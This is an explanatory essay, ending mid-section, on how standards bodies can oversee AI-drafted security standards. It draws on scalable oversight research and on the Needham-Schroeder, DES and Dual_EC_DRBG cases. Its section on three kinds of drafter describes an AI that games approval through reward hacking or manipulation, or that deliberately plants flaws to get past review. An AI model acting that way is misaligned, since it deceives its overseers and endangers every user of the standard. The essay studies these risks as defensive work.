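# Overseeing AI-drafted security standards when the human approver cannot check them

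## Security standards, their approvers and the oversight problem

A security standard is a public document that sets out how products should encrypt data, sign it, or check who is at the other end of a connection. Phone makers, banks and governments follow these standards because two machines can only communicate securely if both use the same rules, and because few organisations could devise safe rules alone. But when everyone follows the same rules, everyone also shares any mistakes in them. One widely shared standard is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By the time NIST (2016) described its methods in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, an international standard had adopted AES, the Wi-Fi standard listed it as the preferred cipher, and version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol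 that protects web traffic, required every implementer to include it. A subtle flaw in the AES standard would therefore have spread to products built to any of these other standards.

Someone has to approve each draft before it becomes a standard, and the approver often knows less cryptography than the drafter. An AI drafter can widen this gap. It can produce a long, fluent document that looks complete, and an approver who lacks the skill to find a flaw in it still has to sign, refuse, or ask for something more. The oversight problem is to determine what such an approver can reasonably rely on.

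A primitive is a basic cryptographic algorithm, such as a cipher, a digital signature scheme, or a hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that uses primitives for a task such as agreeing on a key. The specification is the text that defines how the primitive or protocol works, and an implementation is software or hardware built from that text. The maker of a product can patch a mistake in its implementation, but a mistake in the specification is built into every implementation that follows it faithfully. A protocol can also be flawed even when its primitives are sound. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh attribute many exploitable errors to bad protocol design and careless implementation rather than to flaws in the primitives.

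### How a draft becomes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises the protocols of the internet, TLS among them. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, describe the route. It begins with an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may read and that has no official standing. A working group revises the draft and recommends it to an area director, who looks after one technical field. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF chair, then announces a "last call" of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment, and afterwards decides. A text that passes becomes a Proposed Standard, usually without any requirement that somebody has first built or run it. (Salz and Bradner's document is itself a draft that consolidates older rules. In July 2026 IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*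 page still listed it as under discussion in its working group, so the older rules remained in force.)

The IESG's members sign off on standards by voting, and its ballot rules explain what the votes mean. "Yes" means "I read it, I think it's good stuff, make it so." "No Objection" may mean that the director read the document and found no problem, or that the subject lies outside the director's expertise and the director trusts the others. A third vote, "Discuss", blocks the document until its authors have dealt with a stated concern, and IETF's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) describes the directors who cast it as generalists. Keith (2011), a participant in a mailing-list argument about the voting system, guessed that around three or four directors follow a typical document in depth. That is one person's guess, and an old one, but the ballot rules plainly allow for the situation it describes.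 The IESG may also choose to commission an independent technical review for specifications of great importance.

NIST announces that it intends to write a standard, studies the candidates, publishes a draft, and takes public comments, typically for 30 to 90 days. It commits to answering the comments publicly and may hold another round if the draft changes substantially. The Secretary of Commerce approves NIST's most formal documents, the Federal Information Processing Standards, which cover primitives such as ciphers and hash functions. The Secretary is not expected to check the cryptography and relies on the judgement of NIST's staff, who in turn rely on outside cryptographers to examine what NIST proposes. NIST calls its own formal process "necessary but insufficient" for producing trustworthy standards.

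At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a technical committee prepares the text of a standard, and the national standards bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote on it as a Draft International Standard. According to ISO, the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. According to training material from Standards Norway (2024), a draft that passes goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders choose to hold a final ballot, for which ISO's table of stages allows eight weeks. Each national body consults people in its own country before it votes. Participating members have to vote on their own committee's drafts, but no rule can ensure that each of them has a cryptographer to ask.

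So it is common for approvers to be unable to check the text themselves. At all three bodies, some signatures mean that a procedure took place and that people the signer trusts did not object. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone in the chain understood the text. When a human wrote the draft, the drafter could always have been that person. If an AI system wrote it, the working group or the NIST team may, like the approver, lack a drafter's understanding of the text.

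### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and its missing name

How easily competent people can miss a flaw is best seen in a small case. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder, in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols by which two users of a network could satisfy themselves of each other's identity. One of them uses public-key encryption. Every user has a public key, with which anybody can encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key, which alone can decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a user generates for a single run. Four of its seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. If Alice (A) and Bob (B) already have each other's keys, three remain:

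1. A → B: {Na, A}, encrypted with B's public key
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted with A's public key
3. A → B: {Nb}, encrypted with B's public key

In the Needham-Schroeder public key protocol, Alice sends Bob her nonce Na and her name. Bob sends back Na with his own nonce, Nb, and Alice returns Nb. The argument for the protocol's security is short and persuasive. Only Bob can decrypt Alice's first message, so if Na comes back, Bob must have received it. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so if Nb comes back, Alice must be there. LORIA's *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* gives two properties that should follow: when Bob receives the last message, Alice sent it, and only the two of them know Nb.

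Neither property holds. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, describes an attack that begins when Alice starts an ordinary session with a dishonest user. This intruder decrypts Alice's opening message, re-encrypts the contents with Bob's key, and sends them to Bob, who sees what looks like an opening message from Alice. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. The intruder cannot read the reply but forwards it to her unchanged. Alice is expecting a reply of this form from the intruder, finds her own nonce, Na, in it, and sends back Nb encrypted with the intruder's key. The intruder decrypts Nb, re-encrypts it with Bob's key, and sends it to him, completing the run. Bob now believes that he has a session with Alice, although she never contacted him.

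In Lowe's example of the damage, Bob is a bank, and the intruder sends an order in Alice's name to move £1000 into the intruder's account, including both nonces as proof of identity. This was a realistic worry because the 1978 paper and a later one by Burrows, Abadi and Needham had suggested using the nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages.

The intruder can carry out the attack without breaking the encryption, because Bob's reply does not contain his name and Alice cannot tell that it comes from someone other than the person she is talking to. Lowe's repair adds the name, so the reply becomes {B, Na, Nb}. Alice then sees Bob's name where she expects the intruder's, and she stops. The original protocol violated a general design rule that a message should name a party if its meaning depends on who that party is. Needham, one of the protocol's two designers, had published that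 rule with Abadi in 1994, a year before Lowe's paper appeared.

The attack came seventeen years after the protocol, even though capable reviewers had examined the work and found real problems in it. In 1981 Denning and Sacco pointed out that the protocol gave no assurance that the public keys were current rather than replays of old ones. The sister protocol in the 1978 paper, for users without public keys, had a similar weakness, which *Attacking authentication protocols* (1996) treats as the classic example of its type. The missing name went unnoticed for fourteen years after Denning and Sacco's criticism.

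### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Lowe's paper is three pages long. The attack it describes was hard to find, but a reader who has never studied cryptography can follow it one message at a time and see that it works, without having to trust Lowe.

In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe, and only against attacks that do not exploit properties of the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) analysed the protocol with FDR, a program that checks a mathematical description of a system against a stated requirement. FDR found the attack on the original version and none on the repaired one. This result covered only a small system with few participants, so Lowe had to prove separately that if the small system was secure, so was one of any size. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008),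 in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, objected that the existing proofs rested on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography", meaning that they reasoned about an idealised kind of encryption without showing that real encryption behaves like it. They closed this gap with a proof that required a whole idealised cryptographic library.

All that work concerned three short messages, while a modern specification can run to more than a hundred pages. Each result also depends on its own assumptions about what an attacker can do, and somebody else has to judge those assumptions. No demonstration as short as Lowe's three pages exists for the claim that a design has no flaws.

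This asymmetry matters a great deal to an approver who cannot search for flaws but can still recognise one when somebody lays it out, at least in cases as clear as this. When nobody presents a flaw, the design may be sound, or nobody may have looked hard enough. The approver cannot tell which without information about the search: who looked, for how long, with what skill, and with what reason to report a problem. Repairing a flaw proves little about the rest of the text, as the years after Denning and Sacco's discovery show.

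### Scalable oversight

A closely related problem arises in training AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it scalable oversight, the problem of getting good behaviour from a system when the people in charge can apply the true standard only rarely. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose owners want a result that would please them if they spent a few hours inspecting it. They cannot do that for every training run, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible.

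In that version the overseer could judge the work properly, given time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge directly, such as managing the security of a large computer network. It proposes iterated amplification, in which a human expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the AI system, and combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answers, improves, and helps with harder questions. One of the paper's examples, which could have come from a standards body, is identifying the largest risks in implementing a hundred-page design document.

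It is unclear whether a person could split that question usefully. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, but a fixed program did the splitting instead of a human. They acknowledged that this did not show whether people can break up real tasks. The Needham-Schroeder protocol gives some reason for doubt. Each of its messages looks fine by itself, and so does a single run between honest users. The flaw only shows when two runs overlap, so an expert who divided the review message by message would have found nothing wrong with any of the three messages.

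*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much help the human needs. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others are too hard to perform, but a person can still judge the result. In the hardest tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to detect, so someone has to point it out before the human can judge the answer. The claimed flaw may itself be a mistake, and someone may have to point that out too. The paper proposes that competing AI systems do this in a debate before a human judge. Judging a specification with an undiscovered flaw is one of these hardest tasks. An ordinary reader could judge the Needham-Schroeder protocol only after Lowe published the flaw in it.

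Later writers included the difference in ability in the definition. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Both versions of the problem are relevant to standards. As long as human cryptographers can find the flaws in an AI system's drafts, the approver has roughly the robot owner's problem. Good inspection is possible but slow and expensive, so the standards body has to decide where to use it. If the AI system becomes better than every available cryptographer, that inspection is unavailable at any price, and only the harder version of the problem applies.

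Practice lags well behind theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes giving the weaker overseer more computing power, or having strong systems debate each other, and warns that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

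Specifications are a hard case even by the standards of this field, mostly because using them reveals so little about their flaws. Users soon notice when an AI-written program crashes, but a flawed security protocol can work normally until someone attacks it. For example, every run of the Needham-Schroeder protocol between honest users succeeds in the absence of an attack, despite the protocol's security flaw.

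The usual engineering tests do not help much either. To promote a specification from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard, the IETF asks for at least two independent implementations that work together, and for widespread and successful use. This tests well for ambiguity, because two teams who read an unclear sentence differently will build products that fail to connect. But it would not have exposed the flaw in the 1978 protocol, because two correct implementations would have connected without trouble while the intruder could still have deceived users of both.

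Serious flaws are also rare, and they surface late. An approver who signs a handful of documents a year, and hears about a flaw a decade later, has almost no way to learn which signatures were mistakes. Training an AI drafter has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues noted that feedback which takes years to arrive is very slow to learn from, so developers tend to substitute something they can measure at once. For a standard, the obvious substitute is approval. The delay also increases the repair work, because every product that adopts the standard before the flaw is found has to be fixed.

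### Three kinds of drafter

What an approver should make of a draft depends partly on what produced it, and here it helps to separate three cases.

The simplest case is a drafter that tries to write a sound specification and gets something wrong, as Needham and Schroeder did. An approver can work with this drafter because its explanations are honest, if sometimes mistaken, and asking it to look again has some value. A second reviewer with different habits also has a fair chance of seeing what it overlooked.

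A drafter that optimises for approval is a harder problem, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Amodei and colleagues use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well while defeating the purpose of the score, as when a cleaning robot covers a mess with something it cannot see through. Christiano and colleagues feared that a system trained on user satisfaction might keep up "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate people into giving high ratings. If a developer rewards a system whenever approvers accept its drafts, the system learns to write what approvers accept. If those approvers cannot detect subtle flaws, the reward does nothing to discourage them, but it strongly encourages clear prose, confident explanations and a thorough-looking section on security. A non-expert would otherwise take these features as signs of care, but with this drafter they are no longer good evidence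 of it.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a partial remedy. If a thorough evaluation determines the reward, even on rare occasions, the system gains by being open about its work instead of hiding its mistakes. This works for security standards only to the extent that a thorough evaluation can find the flaw, and experts evaluating the Needham-Schroeder protocol missed its flaw for seventeen years.

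A drafter may also intend harm, deliberately putting a flaw in the specification and trying to get it through review. The best-known suspected case among human drafters is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and that many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency designed with a back door. Researchers working on AI "control" prepare for a similar threat by looking for safeguards that would hold even if a model were deliberately trying to subvert them. However, as *Comprehension Audits* also reports, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that such safeguards make a powerful, potentially misaligned system safe to deploy.

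If the drafter may plant flaws deliberately, a reviewer's past success is weaker evidence than it seems. A method that catches nine in ten accidental flaws might do much worse with deliberate ones, because the drafter can choose the kind that the method misses. The drafter's account of its design choices also loses most of its value, as does a second opinion from anyone who may share its aims.

An approver can seldom tell from the text alone which of the three they are dealing with. If someone had left Bob's name out of the 1978 protocol on purpose, its three messages would read the same. Any evidence that distinguishes the cases has to come from outside the document, beginning with a record of how the draft was written and who has examined it since.

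## Finding out what an AI system wrote and who has checked it

The simplest way to learn how a draft was written is to ask its authors. In February 2026, participants on the IETF's general mailing list debated whether to require authors to answer, in a thread Nick Hilliard had opened about "AI slop" in working groups. Bob Hinden liked the idea of making authors disclose that they had written an Internet-Draft with AI tools. Levine (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, expected people who submitted the worst AI-written drafts to lie. Some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others would have a reason to hide the truth, such as an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC (a finished IETF document). Levine did not object to asking, but wanted the IETF to prepare for people who ignored the rule.

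Carpenter (2026), replying in the same thread, proposed asking authors who submit a draft whether they used AI to produce it and, if so, whether they personally verified the AI-generated material. Carpenter thought a routine tick box would bring "no harm, no shame". That might reassure authors who feel embarrassed about using AI, but an author with a bonus at stake would have as much reason to lie as before.

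A week later Huitema (2026), in *AI disclosure*, asked what "generated" meant. An author may repeatedly refine a prompt until the result is acceptable, write a draft and have the AI improve it whole or by paragraph, or begin each sentence and accept or reject the ending the AI proposes. Carpenter answered that the IETF could not reasonably ask for such details, and that the normal process should decide whether AI use mattered in a given case. If AI produced rubbish, Carpenter wrote, "we already know how to deal with it".

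That is probably true of rubbish, which a working group can recognise. But the Needham-Schroeder protocol was not rubbish, and the normal process of its day missed the flaw for seventeen years. The differences between Huitema's examples also matter more to an approver than Carpenter's answer allows, because some authors will understand their drafts much better than others. An author who wrote a draft and had an AI system polish the English already understood the design, while one who kept changing the prompt until the result looked right may know only that it looks right. Both would answer yes to the first question, and both could honestly answer yes to the second, because it does not define verifying.

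### The readers' time

Many complaints about AI-written contributions are about how much of other people's time they take up. Farrell and Feng wrote their draft, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026), after an exchange in which Feng used AI to put ideas into English, and Farrell recognised the style and stopped engaging. (LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.) Farrell complains of "walls of text", of replies that arrive faster than a person could have written them, and of senders who never seem unsure what anyone else meant. Since readers cannot tell how much thought a human has put into such a message, Farrell thinks ignoring it is the only rational response, but concedes that this will not work once AI use becomes common.

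The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, has had the same argument. Herman (2026), in *LLMs and Agents usage in the CCG*, replied to a discussion that Mahmoud Alkhraishi opened for the chairs of W3C's Credentials Community Group. The chairs, who already blocked bots from their mailing list, asked why the community should take the time to read something nobody had taken the time to write. They also pointed out that language models can make subtle errors in technical documents, and that nonsense slips more easily into long-winded text. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) lists the same two risks and calls the extra reading "second-hand burdening".

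An approver who relies on a working group to have read the draft should take these complaints seriously. AI tools have made it very easy to write a hundred pages, but a human reader still needs about as long as before to check them.

### Two proposals at the IETF

Carpenter's later draft, *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), makes the listed authors and editors responsible for everything in an RFC, including anything AI generated. It does not allow an AI tool to be listed as an author. It treats using AI to correct grammar or translate a draft the same as using a spelling checker. Another clause would expect authors to say in the acknowledgements if AI created a substantial part of the document, but whether to include that clause is still marked as an open issue.

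The duty to disclose changed more than once between June and August. On 5 June Carpenter marked the clause as an open issue, and four days later changed "must" to "is expected to". Later that month Carpenter added a list of principles to the draft, then called *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship*. The list included AI-generated material among the sources that authors must acknowledge. By August the mention of AI-generated material had been removed, perhaps only to tidy the list.

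The timing is a bigger problem for an approver, because the guidelines apply only to the final approved copy sent to the RFC production staff. An approver could therefore sign before any disclosure was due. Carpenter leaves it to the approving body to verify that authors have followed the guidelines, but does not describe how it could do so.

None of this is binding yet. In June, Carpenter asked for the relevant working group to consider adopting the draft despite its open issues. The IETF's tracker listed the late-June version as an individual's draft with no publication stream. The 3 August version expires on 4 February 2027.

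Farrell and Feng cover emails, slides and online comments, and deliberately leave out the text of specifications. They recommend, very tentatively, that people form a position before using AI, check that the output expresses it, and be open about how they work. They also consider it acceptable to ask a sender publicly about AI use, if the question is not an accusation. They recommend more firmly that the IETF develop its own guidelines. The tracker listed their 6 August version as an individual draft too, and Farrell does not expect it to become an RFC.

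Feng reviews AI output by checking whether it says what Feng meant. This works well for an email, because the sender knows the intended meaning, but much less well for a security specification. If the AI system made the design choices, the human has no earlier intention to compare them with. And even a specification that expresses its author's intention perfectly can still be insecure, as Needham and Schroeder's was.

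### What other standards bodies ask people to vouch for

ISO used to tell its committee members not to put AI-generated text into any ISO content. The 2026 version of *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which ISO now shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, relaxes the ban. Members may use generated text if the tool comes from either organisation's secretariat or, where permitted, from a national member body. In the guidance's list of examples, members may correct and edit a draft standard with a secretariat tool, but the entry for a national body's tool is "maybe". Members may use privately obtained tools only for brainstorming, research and emails. The list does not include writing the technical content of a standard from scratch, although it is not presented as complete.

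Basing these distinctions on who licensed the tool helps protect copyright and confidential information, but it has no bearing on whether the draft is secure. On security, the guidance tells members to verify AI output and not to let AI replace their own participation or decisions, but it does not tell them to declare in the draft that they used AI.

In a note, the W3C Advisory Board treats the use of a language model as a personal choice, holds each person responsible for their own output, and suggests guardrails for those who use one. W3C describes the note as the Board's first public position statement. The Board has endorsed it, but W3C and its members have not. In April 2026 the chairs of the credentials group wrote that no rules were yet in place. The options they offered their members ranged from a complete ban to disclosed use, with a human reviewing and approving everything.

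The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes both standards and research papers, and has a more precise disclosure rule for the papers. IEEE's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Text* require authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output, and briefly explain how extensively they used it. An approver would want the same information about a draft standard. The rule suggests that Carpenter gave up too early on asking for details, since IEEE already asks its authors for them.

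If ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a rule on this, it would probably be in the Directives, which include its technical working procedures and which ETSI (2026) reissued on 1 September.

NIST's "zero drafts" pilot project prepares standards about AI. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST collects the views of interested parties, writes a preliminary draft from them, takes further comments, and submits the result to a standards body. The first zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), lists two people as its authors, Razvan Amironesei and Jesse Dunietz, though the project's name might suggest machine-written text. NIST has also chosen the testing of AI systems as a topic. Because the pilot concerns standards about AI, it sets no precedent for approving a security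 standard that an AI system drafted.

A person who puts their name to AI-written text therefore vouches for different things under different rules. Under Carpenter's proposal and the W3C note, they accept the blame for mistakes, which gives them some reason to be careful, though not a strong one if a mistake may not be discovered for many years. IEEE's authors vouch for where the text came from. IEC and ISO expect members to have checked the text, which is what an approver most needs, but in their guidance they neither define a sufficient check nor ask members to record what they did.

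### How far AI drafting has gone

A few people have talked openly about using AI to write specifications. Herman lists co-authoring several IETF drafts among jobs done with software tools, and Feng plans to use AI for drafts and RFCs as well as email. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Driven Web Standards Specification Community Group* (2025) announced a group to explore AI systems that help people develop web standards. None of these drafts and plans is an approved security standard. But an approved standard could contain a good deal of AI-written text without anyone outside knowing, because the IEC and ISO guidance does not require authors to declare it and Carpenter's proposal leaves open whether they should.

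New protocols that let AI agents call software tools and pass tasks to each other offer some indirect evidence about the kinds of gap to expect in young specifications. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) analysed five such protocols that had emerged since 2024, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose software kits get more than 97 million downloads a month. Zheng and Zhang do not say whether AI systems wrote any of the specifications, so their results do not give an error rate for AI drafters.

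They first extracted every clause that affects behaviour or security and recded how strongly each was worded, from "MUST" down to no requirement. For MCP this gave 37 clauses from eight documents. They turned the clauses into a formal model, a precise mathematical description of the protocol and its attacker. A program then explored every state that a small version of the model could reach, looking for any that broke one of eleven security principles. It found 33 violations across the five protocols. For example, one principle is that an agent must not pass on more authority than it has, but the specification of the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) does not forbid this.

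The figure of 33 depends partly on Zheng and Zhang's judgment. They chose the eleven principles, and some of the violations are cases where a specification breaks none of its own rules but omits something they consider necessary. They do label these cases separately. People also had to interpret the prose and may have introduced errors. The models contained only two or three agents, so a principle that held in them might still fail in a larger system. Some findings remain under coordinated disclosure, and outsiders cannot check them all until the full evaluation appears.

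Even so, reviewing one document at a time can miss flaws that appear only when protocols are combined. Zheng and Zhang modelled five ways of connecting agent protocols and checked 21 security properties. Twenty failed, and analysing the protocols individually could not have detected any of those failures. In one case, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol could go ahead without it through another protocol that has no consent step. Similarly, the Needham-Schroeder flaw appeared only when two runs overlapped. An author could check every line of an AI-written draft, truthfully declare it verified, and still miss a flaw that comes from combining protocols, because it lies partly in somebody else's document.

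### What a declaration is worth to an approver

A truthful statement that AI wrote much of a draft is useful, mostly because it gives the approver a reason to find out whether any person understands the design. The draft may still be good, and an author who used AI only to improve the English may have produced a better draft by doing so.

A denial of AI use is weaker evidence if Levine is right about who will lie. Suppose that 100 drafts arrive, that AI wrote 40 of them, and that ten of the 40 are poor. If the people who submitted those ten deny using AI and the other 30 admit it, the approver receives 30 declared drafts, none of them poor, and 70 undeclared drafts that include the ten. Giving the declared drafts extra scrutiny would then miss those ten.

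The value of a claim to have verified the text depends on who makes it. A cryptographer who spent a month on the draft and an engineer who read it once could both make it sincerely, and people who approve a lot of AI output may come to make it without much thought. A human author can also answer both of Carpenter's questions truthfully without knowing whether the AI system made an honest mistake, wrote whatever would win approval, or planted a flaw.

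The first question may not stay informative for long. In a comment that Farrell and Feng recorded, someone compared declarations of AI use to cookie banners, which are now so common that they are of little use. If nearly every author uses AI, nearly every honest answer will be yes. Answers about verification would still vary, and they would identify people who say they have checked the draft. The approver can ask those people which parts they checked, how, and whether they could defend the design without the AI system's help.

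## When the drafter knew more than the approver: DES and Dual_EC_DRBG

Standards bodies had to approve work they could not fully evaluate long before AI systems could draft standards. In the two best-documented cases, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was the more skilled party, and the public got no explanation of some important choices. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from strengthening a standard or from weakening it in a way only it can exploit. DES turned out to have a hidden strength, while Dual_EC_DRBG almost certainly had a back door, a secret way around its security.

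### DES: better tables and a shorter key

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect sensitive government data. It had no cryptographers on staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions, as Kostyuk and Landau recount in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022). A modified version of IBM's submission became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

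DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear, and a purely linear cipher is trivial to break, so the security of DES depends heavily on the numbers in the tables. The tables differed from those in Lucifer, the earlier IBM cipher on which DES was based. The government published the DES tables in full, but nobody explained the changes, and many people suspected a back door.

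A member of the IBM team published an explanation seventeen years later, in Coppersmith (1994), *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 the team knew about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages, each pair differing in a chosen way, and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The team designed the tables to break up such patterns. For example, if two inputs to a table differ in exactly one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. Another rule says that of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight, or one in four, may produce the same output difference. If the tables behave roughly independently, a pattern that must pass through ten of them survives at most about once in a million tries.

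Outside researchers rediscovered the attack in the late 1980s, and it reached the open literature in 1990. To use it against DES, an attacker would have to choose about 160 trillion messages and get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt them. Coppersmith considered this infeasible. According to him, the design rules stayed secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed the attack and ended the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

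Coppersmith helped design the tables, admits to "strong opinions" about DES, and wrote partly to dispel the suspicion of a back door. But anyone can test his main claim by checking the published tables against the published rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules by studying the tables. Who deserves the credit is less clear. Coppersmith describes an IBM design with technical advice from the NSA, while Edward Felten, a computer scientist who later reviewed NIST's work, credits the NSA with suggesting the improvement.

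Critics had a much better case against the key length. Lucifer had a 128-bit key and IBM wanted 64 bits for DES, but the standard specified 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key gave an attacker 256 times fewer to try than a 64-bit key. Kostyuk and Landau report that an internal NSA history later confirmed that the agency had pressed for the shorter key. Felten knew of no technical justification for it, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. In 1998 a special-purpose machine that cost $250,000 broke a DES message in 56 hours. At that speed, the same search with a 64-bit key would have taken about twenty months.

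So the critics were wrong about the tables, which few of them could evaluate, and right about the key, whose length anyone could see.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: the warnings by date

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator, a source of the unpredictable bits that products use to make secret keys. It uses two published constants, which the NSA supplied. Whoever chose the constants could know a relation between them that made the generator's output predictable.

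The generator entered a draft standard in 2003 at X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry under the rules of ANSI, the national standards institute. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA was clever to start at ANSI and ISO, because few academic cryptographers take part in either. ANSI's membership fee keeps most universities out, and only national standards bodies can join ISO.

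In October 2004 NIST staff asked where the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG came from. The answer, relayed by a company called Cygnacom, was that "NSA had told not to talk about it." By 2005 members of the X9 committee, including NIST, knew that a back door was possible. Two researchers had described it and a way to avoid it in a patent application that January. The committee responded by adding an optional method for generating different constants.

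In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased, like a weighted die. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko soon improved on the result. Both papers arrived after the comment deadline but before NIST had finished editing. The NSA said the bias did not need fixing, and NIST accepted this. According to Felten, people later discovered that the obvious fix, discarding some of the output, would also have removed the possible back door.

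NIST published the standard in June 2006, with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators. Kostyuk and Landau call it a Federal Information Processing Standard, but it was a Special Publication, a less formal type that the Secretary of Commerce does not have to approve. Some of the text described Dual_EC_DRBG favorably. Project Bullrun, a website documenting the affair, quotes a statement that only this generator had security "related to a hard problem in number theory."

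In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible back door in a short talk at a major cryptography conference. X9 and NIST discussed the matter again and kept the generator. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about the possible back door in *Wired*, and NIST replied that it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. A January 2012 revision of the standard still included it. More than 50 cryptographic products that passed NIST's validation programme implemented it, and RSA Security made it the default in a widely sold toolkit. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so.

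On 5 September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. According to the archived encyclopaedia article *Dual EC DRBG*, internal memos indicated that the NSA had worked to become the standard's sole editor. Five days after the first reports, NIST reopened the standard for comment, and that month it advised against using the generator. It removed the generator in April 2014, almost eight years after approving it.

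The evidence that the NSA held the secret is strong but circumstantial. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, considered a back door "almost certain", and Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft reviewed the same history and saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage by either agency. In 2006, the possibility alone was a good reason for NIST to leave the generator out.

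### What the outside reviewers found

Felten, Lipner and Rivest, three of the seven outside experts whose reports NIST's advisory committee published in July 2014, found that the agency had lacked the expertise it needed. At the time, NIST had nobody on staff who specialised in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG. Kostyuk and Landau count four cryptographers there in all. The four had many other projects, and on this one they concentrated on the generators they understood and left the NSA to handle its own.

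One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency should have asked whether to approve any algorithm in which a back door was even possible, rather than whether it thought there was one. Answering that question takes much less skill and requires no opinion about the NSA's character. By 2005 NIST already knew that a back door was possible in Dual_EC_DRBG.

The NSA's main argument for keeping its constants was that devices already used them. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer on the panel, found this argument very weak. Two machines can communicate without using the same random-number generator, though they do need the same cipher, so other constants would not have broken compatibility. The standard did allow them, but its text discouraged their use, and a product had to include the original constants to pass NIST's validation. NIST knew of nobody who had asked it to validate different ones.

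The reviewers also found that NIST's records were poor. People had raised the same problems informally several times over the years, in meetings and elsewhere, and NIST could not always show what it had decided or why. The review is limited by these gaps, and because the experts worked for only a few weeks and relied mostly on NIST's own reconstruction. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but lacked the information to say whether it had also been complicit. Vint Cerf of Google thought that NIST was probably too hard on itself.

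The most useful report for a non-expert approver came from a non-expert. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk and legal officer, wrote that she was "neither a cryptographer nor a technologist" and proposed safeguards that mostly require neither skill:

- Keep one file, with one person responsible for it, that lists every problem anyone raises and how it was resolved.
- Disclose where contributions came from if the contributor has a conflict of interest, and get a second or independent review of them.
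- Consider excluding such contributors from the final decision on their own work.
- Pay for an independent review if a proposal is unusually complex or important, or if the origin of a significant part is questionable.

Richey thought the people evaluating Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have done more to disclose its origin if there had been established procedures for conflicts of interest. That seems right, since the file would have shown an unanswered question from 2004 next to a known possibility of a back door. But the safeguards would still have worked only if somebody had been willing to act on the file.

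### What NIST changed

NIST had released a draft of its new rules in February 2014, before the panel met. Richey complained that the draft read as though nothing had gone wrong. NIST published the final version in March 2016 as NIST IR 7977. It does not mention Dual_EC_DRBG either, but several of its rules address what happened.

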